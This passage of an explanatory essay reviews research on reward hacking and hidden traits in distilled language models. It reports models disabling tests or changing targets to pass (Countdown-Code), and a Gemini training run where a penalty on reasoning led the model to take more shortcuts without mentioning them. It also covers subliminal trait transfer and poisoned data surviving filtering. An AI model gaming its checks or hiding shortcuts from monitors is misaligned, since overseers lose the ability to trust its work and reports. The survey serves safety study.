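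The researchers first applied RL directly to eight instruction-tuned models, and only two learned to game the test. They then took models that had not learned to do this and fine-tuned them on solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini before applying RL. They had kept every solution that passed the test, a common way to clean such data, but about 1.2% of the 15,599 solutions had passed by cheating.

After this distillation, the students almost never cheated. But within 100 steps of RL, several had started to, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached rates of 80% to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. RL without the distillation examples had not produced this cheating in the Qwen models. A researcher who tested only the distilled Qwen models would have missed how often they gamed graders after RL.

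The proportion of bad examples, meaning those that involved cheating, also mattered. In a further experiment with 2,000 examples, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at about 19% when 5% of the examples were bad, and at about 50% when 10% or 20% were. Llama-3.2-3B's rate reached about 80% in all three cases, but more slowly with fewer bad examples.

The researchers also argue that distillation determines how a model cheats. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, trained with SFT and then RL, nearly always disabled the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with RL alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. Their explanation is plausible, since o4-mini sometimes rewrote the test, but the two models also differ in size. Training the same model both ways would settle whether distillation caused the difference.

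Rewards can also change what a model writes about its cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

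The 61% drop is in how often terms related to hacking appeared, not in the number of shortcuts. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the fuller account from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which adds that features of solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. If the number of shortcuts rose by the same proportion, the number the model took openly fell by only about 10%. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without access to the reasoning, the frequency of the terms stayed about the same. This is evidence that the penalty caused the change, though the affected run was small and not part of any production model.

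A student of the penalized model would learn from text in which more of the cheating goes unmentioned. If a developer removed every solution whose reasoning admits to a shortcut, the filter would miss 112 of every 1,000 solutions with shortcuts at the start of Google's run and 364 at the end. In *Countdown-Code*, fewer than 200 bad examples were enough to teach a model to cheat.

Something like reward hacking can happen without a task reward: in on-policy distillation, a student can earn high scores from its teacher with bad answers. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) compares the scores that different teachers gave to a student's answers before training. Higher-scoring answers were more often correct when JustRL was the teacher, but less often correct when Qwen3-4B was. Qwen3-4B also gave some of its highest scores to rare, defective answers. Training then made those answers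 more common until the student's performance collapsed. Excluding them from training allowed the student to recover.

### Traits that the text doesn't show

In *Countdown-Code*, the cheating was visible in the training text. Cloud, Le and colleagues (first released in 2025, published in *Nature* in April 2026) tested whether a student can also pick up a trait from text that doesn't mention it. In one experiment, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They filtered out anything that referred to the trait and fine-tuned a student on the rest, and the student came to prefer owls too. The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models.

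*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeats the experiment with three open models and adds chess moves as a second kind of unrelated text. Each student has a matched control, trained on text from the same model without the instruction, so that changes caused by fine-tuning itself aren't counted as transmission. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) cites work on more worrying traits, including a study of unsafe behaviour passing between AI agents through distillation and another of poisoned data that can survive filtering.

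This kind of transfer requires a shared base model, and R1's students started from Qwen and Llama models, so they probably inherited little this way. Most of what they learned from R1 should be visible in the R1 text they were trained on, including any gaming that DeepSeek's filters missed.

Unlike its students, R1 learned from text written by a model that shared its base, DeepSeek-V3-Base. R1 could therefore have picked up hidden traits from the first round of RL that its students did not, even though DeepSeek trained them all on the same samples. Hidden traits could also pass between models in any experiment where an RL-trained model teaches a fresh copy of its own base, so part of the resemblance between the two may have causes that can't be found by reading the training data.
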